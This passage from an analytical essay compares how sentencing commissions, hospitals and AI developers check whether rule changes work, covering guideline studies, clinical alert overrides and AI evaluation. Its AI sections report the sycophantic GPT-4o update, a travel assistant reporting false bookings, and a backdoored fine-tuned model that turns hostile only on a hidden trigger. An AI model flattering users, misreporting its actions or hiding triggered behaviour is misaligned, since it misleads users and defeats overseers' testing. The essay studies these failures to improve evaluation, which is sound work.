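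In other cases the models disagreed but all of them passed. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The graders accepted both kinds of answer, although the ones with suggestions were clearly more useful. Similarly, Virginia's sentencing ranges are broad enough that judges can give different sentences without any being recorded as a departure.

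The graders themselves often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. On average, two graders agreed about 72% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. With an average fault rate of 40%, two graders judging at random would agree in 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this effect:

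kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Many of the disputes were about what a rule meant. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. The Model Spec's wording did not settle which was right.

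A developer should take a dispute like this to the people who wrote the clause and ask each of them separately what the model should have done. If they agree, they can add the case to the specification as an example. If they disagree, the developer hasn't yet decided what the rule is, and retraining won't make the model follow it consistently.

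## Checking whether a change to the guidance worked

If the federal Commission cuts the toy-gun increase from three levels to one, and a year later fewer judges depart in toy-gun robberies, the change may have worked. But the Commission may also have started counting departures differently, or the earlier rate may have been high by chance. Even if the amendment changed sentences, it may have changed some that the Commission meant to leave alone.

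### Does guidance change decisions at all?

A judge who sentences within the range might have chosen the same sentence without the guidelines. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, point out that people in court may share the preferences the guidelines express. To get round this problem, they used mistakes people made when calculating recommendations on Maryland's worksheets.

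Suppose two similar offenders should both have a recommendation of two to four years, but someone adds up one worksheet wrongly and the judge sees three to six. If, over many such pairs, judges give longer sentences to the offenders with inflated worksheets, the recommendation must be influencing them. This works only if the mistakes have nothing to do with the case. A prosecutor who rounds up for defendants he thinks are dangerous would spoil the comparison. An organisation could test its AI adviser's influence in the same way after finding a bug that had altered some recommendations at random.

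Some federal offences have no guideline, which makes another comparison possible. Many are state crimes, such as child endangerment, that federal courts try because they happened on federal or tribal land. The manual tells judges to use the guideline for the most similar offence or, if none is similar enough, to rely on the general sentencing statute. Judges disagree about when an offence is similar enough, so people convicted of the same crime may be sentenced with a guideline or without one.

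In a 2025 article, Merchant compared hundreds of these cases. In almost every category, judges gave harsher sentences when they had no guideline, sometimes ten to fifteen times harsher. The sentences also varied more. Even after adjusting for severity, some parents convicted of child endangerment received two years and others fifteen. One man received 25 years for child abuse, when the national average for an offence like his was three to five. The Commission had not published that average, so nobody in the courtroom knew it.

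The judges themselves decided whether a guideline was similar enough, so this was not a true experiment. Merchant describes two mothers who each drive after drinking and sideswipe another car, slightly hurting the toddler with them. The assault guideline gives a range of zero to six months, so a judge who thinks 30 months is right has a reason to decide that assault isn't similar. Some of the gap could come from severe judges avoiding the guidelines. That would not explain why sentences varied so much among the judges who used no guideline, so the finding about variability is more convincing than the finding about the gap.

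Similarly, *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* reports that introducing state guidelines can contribute to shorter sentences and smaller differences between judges and between racial groups. Guidance seems to change decisions even when judges are free to ignore it. It is much less certain whether a particular amendment changes them in the way its drafters intended.

### Forecasts and outcomes in England and Wales

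The Sentencing Council for England and Wales has to estimate how each new guideline will affect prisons and probation. It publishes the forecast with the guideline and later checks it against what happened. *Estimating the changes in sentencing severity and requirements for prison places* (Isaac, 2021) reviewed the results for 76 offences. Sentencing matched the Council's expectations for 49 offences and differed from them for 18. The evidence for the other nine was unclear.

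That record looks less impressive when the forecasts of no change are separated from the rest.

| The Council's forecast | Outcome matched | Outcome differed | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in sentences | 42 | 13 | 5 | 60 |
| Some change | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

When the Council expected a guideline to change sentences, it was clearly right less than half the time. It was also wrong about at least 13 of the 60 offences where it expected no change. For seven offences, judges used immediate imprisonment more often or imposed longer terms, and the Council had not clearly foreseen any of these increases.

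Isaac estimated the effect on prisons for nine offences, rounding to the nearest 100 places. These had the largest changes:

| Offence | Forecast change in prison places | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0 | +500 | +100 to +800 |
| Grievous bodily harm with intent | +20 to +60 | +300 | 0 to +600 |
| Non-domestic burglary | 0 | +100 | +100 to +200 |
| Sexual assault on a child under 13 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
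| Importing or exporting class A drugs | −30 to −150 (all drug classes) | −100 | −100 |

The nine offences together required about 900 extra prison places a year by 2018, in a system holding about 83,000 people. The true total could be anything from zero to 1,700.

### Why robbery sentences rose

The Council introduced a new robbery guideline in April 2016 and said it would not affect sentence lengths. *Assessing the impact and implementation of the Sentencing Council’s Robbery Definitive Guideline* (Carline, Palmer and colleagues, 2019) found that the average prison sentence, before any reduction for a guilty plea, rose from 5 years to 5 years 4 months.

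Robbery sentences had been getting longer since 2007, so simply comparing the years before and after the new guideline would prove little. The researchers used the earlier trend to project how severe sentences would have been without the guideline. Actual severity jumped above the projected range as soon as the guideline took effect.

Four months sounds small, but it adds up. Courts sentenced about 2,800 adults for robbery in 2017 and sent 88% of them straight to prison, where most would serve half their term. Two extra months inside for each of them comes to

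2,800 × 0.88 × 2/12 ≈ 410 prison places.

Reductions for guilty pleas would lower this figure, but it is well within Isaac's range.

The most likely cause is how the guideline treats weapons. The old guideline put robbers who threatened someone with a weapon in the middle of three levels of seriousness. The new one puts anyone who threatens a victim with a knife, a gun or an imitation gun in the highest of three levels of blame, where the starting point is at least four years. The Council thought this would only confirm existing practice, because its limited data suggested that these robbers already received the toughest sentences. Judges then placed 40% of street robberies in the highest level. In the researchers' statistical model, producing a knife was associated with an extra 18 months in the sentence, and producing a real or imitation gun with an extra 25.

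The judges were following the guideline. When the researchers gave some of them a hypothetical taxi robbery case, they all put it in the category the Council expected. The judges interviewed generally liked the guideline, and those who had noticed that sentences were getting longer approved. A commission that measured only agreement with its guidance would have found no problem.

The study also shows how a change in the data's bias can exaggerate a change in behaviour. On forms that judges filled in, the average sentence for street robbery rose by eight months, from 4 years 3 months to 4 years 11 months. But sentences on the forms were longer on average than those in court records, by two months on the earlier forms and seven months on the later ones. If the same bias applied to street robbery, its increase would account for five of the eight months. The court records cover every case, so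 they are better evidence of the size of the rise.

In February 2021 staff asked the Council whether it wanted to revise the guideline. Average sentences had kept rising up to 2019, according to the Sentencing Council's *Robbery* (2021). Staff thought the Council might have been wrong about how judges used to treat knives and guns, or that the mix of cases might have changed. They also warned that a revision would be awkward, because most people would probably agree that producing a knife makes a robbery very serious.

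That is a fair point, and unforeseen effects are not always unwanted. But keeping the longer sentences would be a deliberate choice by the Council, which said in 2016 that it was leaving sentences as they were.

### An average can hide the problem

The overall figures concealed an unexpected effect of the Council's first assault guideline, from 2011. The Sentencing Council (2018) reported that assault sentences as a whole had become less severe, probably because of common assault, a minor offence with a very large number of cases. But sentences for grievous bodily harm with intent, one of the most serious assaults, had risen by more than the Council forecast.

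The Sentencing Council's *GBH with intent (section 18)* (2018) cites "strong statistical evidence" that the guideline changed sentencing for this offence. In the most serious category, the average sentence before plea reductions rose from 9 years 8 months in late 2011 to 11 years in early 2015. Isaac is more cautious about all such findings, because a new charging policy or a change in the law can coincide with a new guideline. In its evaluation of its guidelines on intimidatory offences, the Council says it cannot establish definitively that they caused the changes in sentences.

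The Council acted on the assault evidence by rewording or moving the factors that had been putting too many cases into the serious categories. The Sentencing Council's *Final Resource Assessment* forecasts that the revised guidelines could reduce the need for prison places by about 500 a year across three assault offences. This forecast is more useful than a promise of greater consistency because later data can show it to be wrong.

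### When the definition changes

A departure rate can fall because the definition of a departure has changed. Virginia's rule on remorse, acceptance of responsibility and assistance, for example, lowers the bottom of the sentencing range. The rule accounts for about nine percentage points of the state's 81.4% concurrence rate, which would otherwise be about 72%.

| Virginia, fiscal 2025 | As reported | With the original bottom of the range |
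|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the guidelines | 81.4% | About 72% |
| Below the guidelines | 9.6% | About 19% |
| Above the guidelines | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Judges sentenced below the original ranges about twice as often as above them, so the near-even split between upward and downward departures that reassures the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission depends on this rule.

The commission says concurrence has stayed at around 80% for more than a decade. If a rule introduced in 2021 now contributes nine points, a steady rate suggests that agreement with the original ranges has fallen. Judges may also be giving some lower sentences because the rule means they no longer have to explain them. The reported rate doesn't show which of these has happened.

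The rule may still be a good one, since remorse is a common reason for leniency and a guideline can reasonably allow for it. But after a change like this, the commission should publish the rate under both definitions for several years.

Less visible definitions also affect whether a sentence counts as a departure. When Virginia judges send someone to certain residential programmes, the commission counts the stay as a set number of months of imprisonment. That number was six at first, seven from fiscal 2008, and twelve since July 2019. If the guidelines recommended ten to fourteen months, a judge who chose such a programme would have departed in 2018 and concurred in 2020. The programmes also changed over this period, so the new conversions may well be more accurate, but anyone comparing those years needs to know that the conversion changed.

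Counting plea agreements differently would be an even easier way to raise the concurrence rate. Suppose plea agreements explained a third of Virginia's 3,326 departures (the share is invented). If the commission counted every agreed sentence as concurrence, the rate would rise from 81.4% to 87.6% without any change in sentencing.

### Rules that seem to improve on their own

Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. Suppose an organisation has 50 rules for its AI adviser, and staff override the advice under each rule 10% of the time in the long run. If each rule applies to 40 cases in a quarter, it will average four overrides, with about a 4% chance of eight or more. So about two of the 50 rules will show an override rate of 20% or higher by chance alone.

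A manager sees the two high rates and has both rules rewritten. Next quarter their rates fall back to around 10%, as they would have without the rewriting, but the rewriting appears to have halved the number of overrides. Statisticians call this kind of fall regression to the mean, and it affects any programme that selects the worst results and measures them again.

In practice some rules really are worse than others, so only part of a high rate is luck. The rate to expect next time, if nobody changes the rule, is roughly

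expected rate = average rate + r × (observed rate − average rate),

where r = T ÷ (T + C). T is the variance of the rules' true rates, and C is the variance that chance adds. For an average rate of 10%, C is 10 × 90 ÷ n in squared percentage points, where n is the number of cases per rule.

Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of three points, so that T is 9. With 40 cases per rule, C is 22.5 and r is about 0.29, so a rule observed at 20% should fall to about 13% next time even if the guidance doesn't change. With 400 cases, C is 2.25, r is 0.8, and the expected rate is 18%. A fall from 20% to 13% would therefore be fairly good evidence that the change worked if there were 400 cases per rule, but no evidence if there were 40.

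A comparison group is a better safeguard than a formula. The organisation could list the rules that look worst, rewrite a randomly chosen half, and leave the others unchanged for one more quarter. If the departure rate falls from 20% to 12% for the rewritten rules and from 20% to 13% for the others, the rewriting lowered the rate by about one percentage point.

Commissions often have very few cases with which to evaluate a change. Virginia widened most of its robbery ranges in 2024, but its commission's 2025 report covers only 34 robbery cases, and the report's text and table are inconsistent about them. If judges' true rate of agreement were 80%, the observed rate in a group that small could easily fall anywhere from about 67% to 93% by chance. It will take several years of cases to tell whether the new ranges are an improvement.

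### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later.

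OpenAI explained in May that the update combined several changes to preference training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company thought each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the travel assistant that reported false bookings, users can rate an agreeable answer above an accurate one.

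The update had passed OpenAI's usual automated tests, and the small share of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead.

The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault because the new training signal rewarded answers that people liked, and the trial measured whether people liked the answers. A sycophantic model should do well on both. The testers' vague impression was better evidence because they were judging the behaviour itself. OpenAI later said it would be willing to block a release over such concerns even when its metrics looked good.

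OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster than a sentencing body could. The English robbery guideline had been in force for nearly five years when staff asked the Council whether to revise it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

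In a control experiment, a model did not become hostile when it was trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad change therefore seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, as well as on the code.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. This version also gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so a developer who didn't know about the trigger could have tested the model thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

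These training examples were deliberately bad, and an ordinary correction is unlikely to have such a dramatic effect. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse this kind of damage. But a developer has to notice the damage first, and it may not think to check for hostility after changing coding advice. By comparison, an amendment to the robbery guideline gives judges no such reason to treat tax offenders differently.

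### Testing a change before and after release

A developer should test a correction on cases kept out of training, including cases unlike the ones that prompted it. For example, Anthropic added a line telling Claude that it need not apologise to people who are needlessly rude. Some test conversations for that line should involve rude users. Others should involve polite users and a real mistake by Claude, for which it should still apologise. A third group should cover unrelated subjects, such as medical questions or programming.

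Before running the tests, the developer should write down the result it expects for each group, including groups where it expects no change. In England and Wales, the forecast of no change was wrong for at least 13 offences. A developer that has predicted no change in medical answers will have to explain any change, which it might otherwise never look for.

#### Releasing the change in stages

The next step is to give the new version to a small random group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Both groups then experience the same news, holidays and other outside events, which removes much of the uncertainty that Isaac describes. The size of the group determines which faults the developer can find. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault, it needs about

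n = 3 ÷ p

conversations, where p is the share of conversations with the fault. A fault in one conversation in 10,000 therefore calls for about 30,000 conversations. Someone also has to recognise the fault, so reviewers should read a random sample as well as the conversations that users complain about. Some harms take time to appear. A user who leaves a job on a flattering model's advice may give it a thumbs-up that day and regret it months later.

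#### Keeping the definitions fixed

The developer should score both versions of the model with the same grader and the same wording of the rules. If it has rewritten a rule, it should also score the old model's answers under the new text. Suppose the old model scores 80% for compliance under the old text, and the new model scores 90% under the new text. If the old model's answers score 88% under the new text, eight of the ten points came from the rewording and only two from a change in the model's behaviour.

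#### Being ready to go back

Before the release, the developer should decide which results would make it restore the old version, and who can order that. It also has to keep the old version working, along with its instructions and filters, since the model may behave differently without them. Restoring the old version can't undo what users have already done on the model's advice. It also brings back the fault the update was meant to fix, so the developer should keep the original complaints and use them to test its next attempt.

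## A comparison from hospitals: reasons for overriding prescribing alerts

Sentencing records help a commission correct rules that judges read and apply themselves. In many hospitals, prescribing rules are built into software that warns doctors when an order looks dangerous. Doctors can override most of these warnings, and the software often prompts them for a reason. Researchers have checked these reasons against patients' records, and some hospitals have used the reasons to find and fix faulty rules.

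### How an alert fires

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin for someone who already takes the cholesterol drug simvastatin. The prescribing software compares the order with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in its table of drug interactions, and shows a warning before accepting the order. Other alerts warn about recorded allergies, unusual doses, or drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys.

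*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with about 5,000 drug interaction rules, used by primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. If an interaction was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs. If it was minor, the software showed a note without interrupting. For interactions in between, the doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose as recommended, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or "other", with a box for an explanation.

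The first two reasons are promises about what the doctor will do next. None of the five says that the alert is wrong.

Other hospitals' lists of override reasons vary widely. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons at ten American sites. One site offered three and another 100, and many sites listed reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions.

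### Checking the reasons against the chart

Doctors in the Harvard-linked practices overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts over three years. Slight and colleagues sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the 496 overrides are not representative of typical doctors. Reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate, mainly by considering how dangerous each pair of drugs was. They then read the patients' charts to see whether they supported the stated reasons.

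| Reason chosen | Appropriate overrides checked | Supported by the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

Monitoring usually meant ordering a test within a set time, such as three weeks for the blood thinner warfarin. Some patients may have had the test elsewhere, but that is unlikely to explain why almost two-thirds of the promises to monitor had no recorded follow-up.

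The last row is surprising. Doctors who chose "other" and left the box empty look careless in the log, but the notes contained a possible reason for most of their overrides. A possible reason is an easier standard to meet than a completed test, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, an analyst who discarded the blank entries and trusted "will monitor" would keep the less reliable group.

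### Reviewers' standards

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Within each study, pairs of reviewers agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97.

That agreement doesn't show that the criteria were sound, because two people can consistently apply criteria that are too strict or too lax. Each research team wrote its own criteria. Two of the studies covered interaction alerts for outpatients from 2009 to 2011, and both found that doctors overrode about 60% of the alerts. Slight and colleagues' reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the other study.

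A study of intensive care in Boston shows that it matters a great deal how reviewers interpret an objection. The software there let clinicians give "Inaccurate warning" as their reason for overriding an alert, the nearest hospital equivalent of the box a federal judge ticks to disagree with a guideline. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, found that clinicians chose this reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and that 22 of the 493 clinicians accounted for all of those.

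The researchers examined 93 of these objections. They upheld 40 of 48 about allergies and 21 of 30 about doses, but none of the 15 about drug interactions. They counted an interaction alert as accurate if the drug combination posed any risk to the patient, however rare the harm. The clinicians may have meant that the alert was useless because nurses were already watching the patient closely. In a larger study of the same hospital's intensive care units, which Poly and colleagues include, reviewers accepted 82% of overrides of interaction alerts.

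Even correct objections rarely led staff to fix the allergy record behind the alert. For example, one patient's reaction to seafood was on file as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. Staff corrected only one of the 48 records during the patients' stay in intensive care, so most of the mistaken alerts could appear again for the next prescriber.

### Clicking past the question

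At two hospitals in Riyadh, the software produced 4.4 million medication alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, and clinicians overrode 95% of them. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues counted the reasons in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). The most common, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which means only that a physician overrode the alert. Another 38% of entries were "no overridden reason selected". Clinicians typed an explanation for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

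Most of the overrides may have been sound. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 and approved 79%. The sample included similar numbers of most alert types, but duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of the real total, so the approval rate for all overrides could differ. The pharmacists approved only 16 of the 37 overrides of new allergy alerts.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes a similar pattern at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers there overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. They chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" as the reason for 43% of the overrides and "Allergy information not correct" for 0.4%. Yet in 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded. Physicians told the researchers informally that they expect these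 alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to a kind of alert after seeing it many times. It makes a high override rate hard to interpret.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts matter. One doctor reads them all, heeds those 50 and overrides the rest. A second doctor reads none of them and happens to cancel one order in 20. Both doctors override 95% of the alerts, but the second cancels only two or three of the 50 orders with important alerts.

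A hospital can tell these doctors apart by comparing how often they override alerts of different importance. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. Whether the patient had previously received the drug also made almost no difference (98.9% against 98.8%). Masud and colleagues acknowledge that habit could explain many of the overrides. These figures suggest that it does, because a doctor who weighed each alert would surely treat a risk of anaphylaxis differently from a history of nausea.

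Repetition also seems to make prescribers more likely to override alerts. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 warnings about drugs and kidney function over three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. These 40 may have grown tired of the alerts, or they may have known their kidney patients better. Reviewers approved only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides, which counts against the second explanation.

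Too many alerts of one type may also make doctors less responsive to other types, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. A hospital that removes the alerts with the highest override rates could therefore delete a good alert that doctors ignore because they see so many bad ones.

### Cranky comments

Free-text comments proved much more useful than override rates at Partners HealthCare, the group that included the Harvard-linked practices. A student researcher there noticed by chance that some doctors had written furious override comments. One alert recommended a beta blocker for heart patients who weren't taking one, and doctors replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it in a separate class that the rule didn't check.

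Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then searched for such faults systematically. They studied alerts such as reminders and treatment recommendations. Of the 282 rules that had fired at least once in 22 months, they took the 120 with at least ten comments and drew up to 50 comments from each, 4,868 in all. One reviewer compared the comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second checked the conclusions.

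The reviewers counted a rule as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if the logic worked as written but missed something important in the chart. For example, one improvable rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, even when the cyclosporine was in eye drops. The reviewers found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules were 27% of all rules that had fired, and the true share could be higher because nobody investigated rules with few comments.

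An alert for low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled sample. When staff corrected the rule, the number of alerts immediately fell from 977 a week to 474.

#### Deciding which comments to read first

Few hospitals can investigate every rule this closely, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking them. The first ranked rules by the share of their alerts that received a comment, and the second by the share of their comments that contained anything on a list of "cranky" words and punctuation. The third used a naive Bayes classifier trained on ten hand-labelled comments per rule. The classifier works like the Bayes calculation for Virginia's reason codes, with words in place of codes, and multiplies the ratios for all the words in a comment. It is called "naive" because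 it treats each word as separate evidence, even when words tend to appear together.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Faulty rule ranked above sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | About 12 | 50% |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 49% |
| Cranky words | 16 | 72% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 74% |

The last column is the area under the curve, a standard measure of ranking. Pairing each of the 75 faulty rules with each of the 45 sound ones gives 3,375 pairs, and the cranky word list put about 2,440 of them in the right order.

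The number of comments predicted faulty alerts no better than chance, but their tone did help identify them. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. The results for both methods may be slightly inflated, because the reviewers also used comments to decide which alerts to investigate. Partners began sending the team that maintains the rules a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours and the cranky ones highlighted, rather than using either method as a filter.

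### Newer ways to revise alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 comments on alerts in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, gave GPT-4 3,919 comments on eight alerts and asked it to summarise why clinicians had overridden them. Two physicians wrote their own summaries, and five experts rated all the summaries without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 scored 3.4 for completeness and the physicians scored 2.7. Both scored 4.5 for accuracy.

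This is good evidence that a language model can read the comments, and newer models should do it better. But the study did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts. A summary of common themes could also leave out the one comment about eye drops that explains the fault, so a hospital should keep the original comments searchable.

Hospitals can also use override data to decide which alerts to examine first. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, took the list to a panel of more than 30 specialists. The study excluded interaction and allergy alerts. One alert, which clinicians overrode 99% of the time, prompted physicians to verify a patient's home medications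 before the pharmacists had finished their part of the work. The panel attributed four of the eight alerts with steadily high numbers to regulatory requirements. The hospital could see that clinicians rejected these alerts but couldn't simply remove them, just as a sentencing commission can't simply remove a rule that Congress has fixed.

Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, surged in April 2023, although nobody had changed its logic. The hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. The policy change was part of the cause, and someone inspecting only the software would have missed it.

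Masud and colleagues suggest using patients' histories to suppress allergy alerts. They estimate that this could eliminate 52% to 70% of them, depending on whether the hospital counts any earlier use of the drug or only use after the allergy was recorded. The idea is sensible, but a patient who received a drug may not have tolerated it, so the software should first check for a reaction after the earlier dose.

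Some hospitals have replaced fixed rules with machine learning. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that a system called MedGuard flagged 2.3% of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 57% of its alerts. That is a high rate for this field, but in some of those cases the doctor only added a missing diagnosis to the record, and the study had no comparison group.

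### Evidence on harm

Masud and colleagues cite research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of injury from a drug. But most interactions that software can detect don't harm patients. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, a study of five Australian hospitals, pharmacists identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient.

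A doctor who ignored every such warning would see no harm about 99.5% of the time, which helps explain how the habit forms. The low rate also makes it hard to prove that removing an alert is safe. A hospital would need about 15,600 potential interactions in each group to detect a rise in harm from 0.5% to 0.75%, by the sample-size formula for blind re-review. It would need more in practice, because many interactions occur in the same patients.

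The existing studies are too weak to fill this gap in the evidence. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that only two of 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal changes. Fewer alerts and higher acceptance are worth having, but neither shows that patients are safer.

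Harm can also come from advice that clinicians accept. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a language model that advised staff at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these recommendations remained in the final notes, so a log of overrides would not include them. The model's advice also fully removed a risk in the clinician's first draft in 118 cases.

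### How hospitals compare with courts

Several problems from the sentencing records recur in hospitals. "Physician approved override" is as uninformative as Virginia's "judicial discretion", and reasons were missing more than twice as often in Riyadh as in Virginia. Doctors also avoid having overrides recorded. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a Korean study, found that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert later prescribed the same drug again. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

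Free text is valuable in both settings, particularly when the menu has no option for disagreement. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors could respond to a blood pressure alert with reasons such as "will review chart", but some of their 98 comments disagreed with the recommendation. The gibberish from Riyadh shows the risk of requiring an explanation every time. An optional comment box will collect fewer entries, but a larger share should come from people who have something to say.

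The two Riyadh hospitals recorded roughly as many overrides in a week as there are departures by all federal judges in a year. At that pace, haste is a more likely cause of a misleading code than strategy. Clinicians also have no appeal court to satisfy, so they have less reason to choose the code that is easiest to defend. The closest equivalent to an appeal is review by a pharmacist. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that pharmacists at one teaching hospital recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations.

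Hospitals can also confirm that a complaint is correct more easily than sentencing commissions can, because a reviewer can check it against the patient's chart and the logic of the rule.
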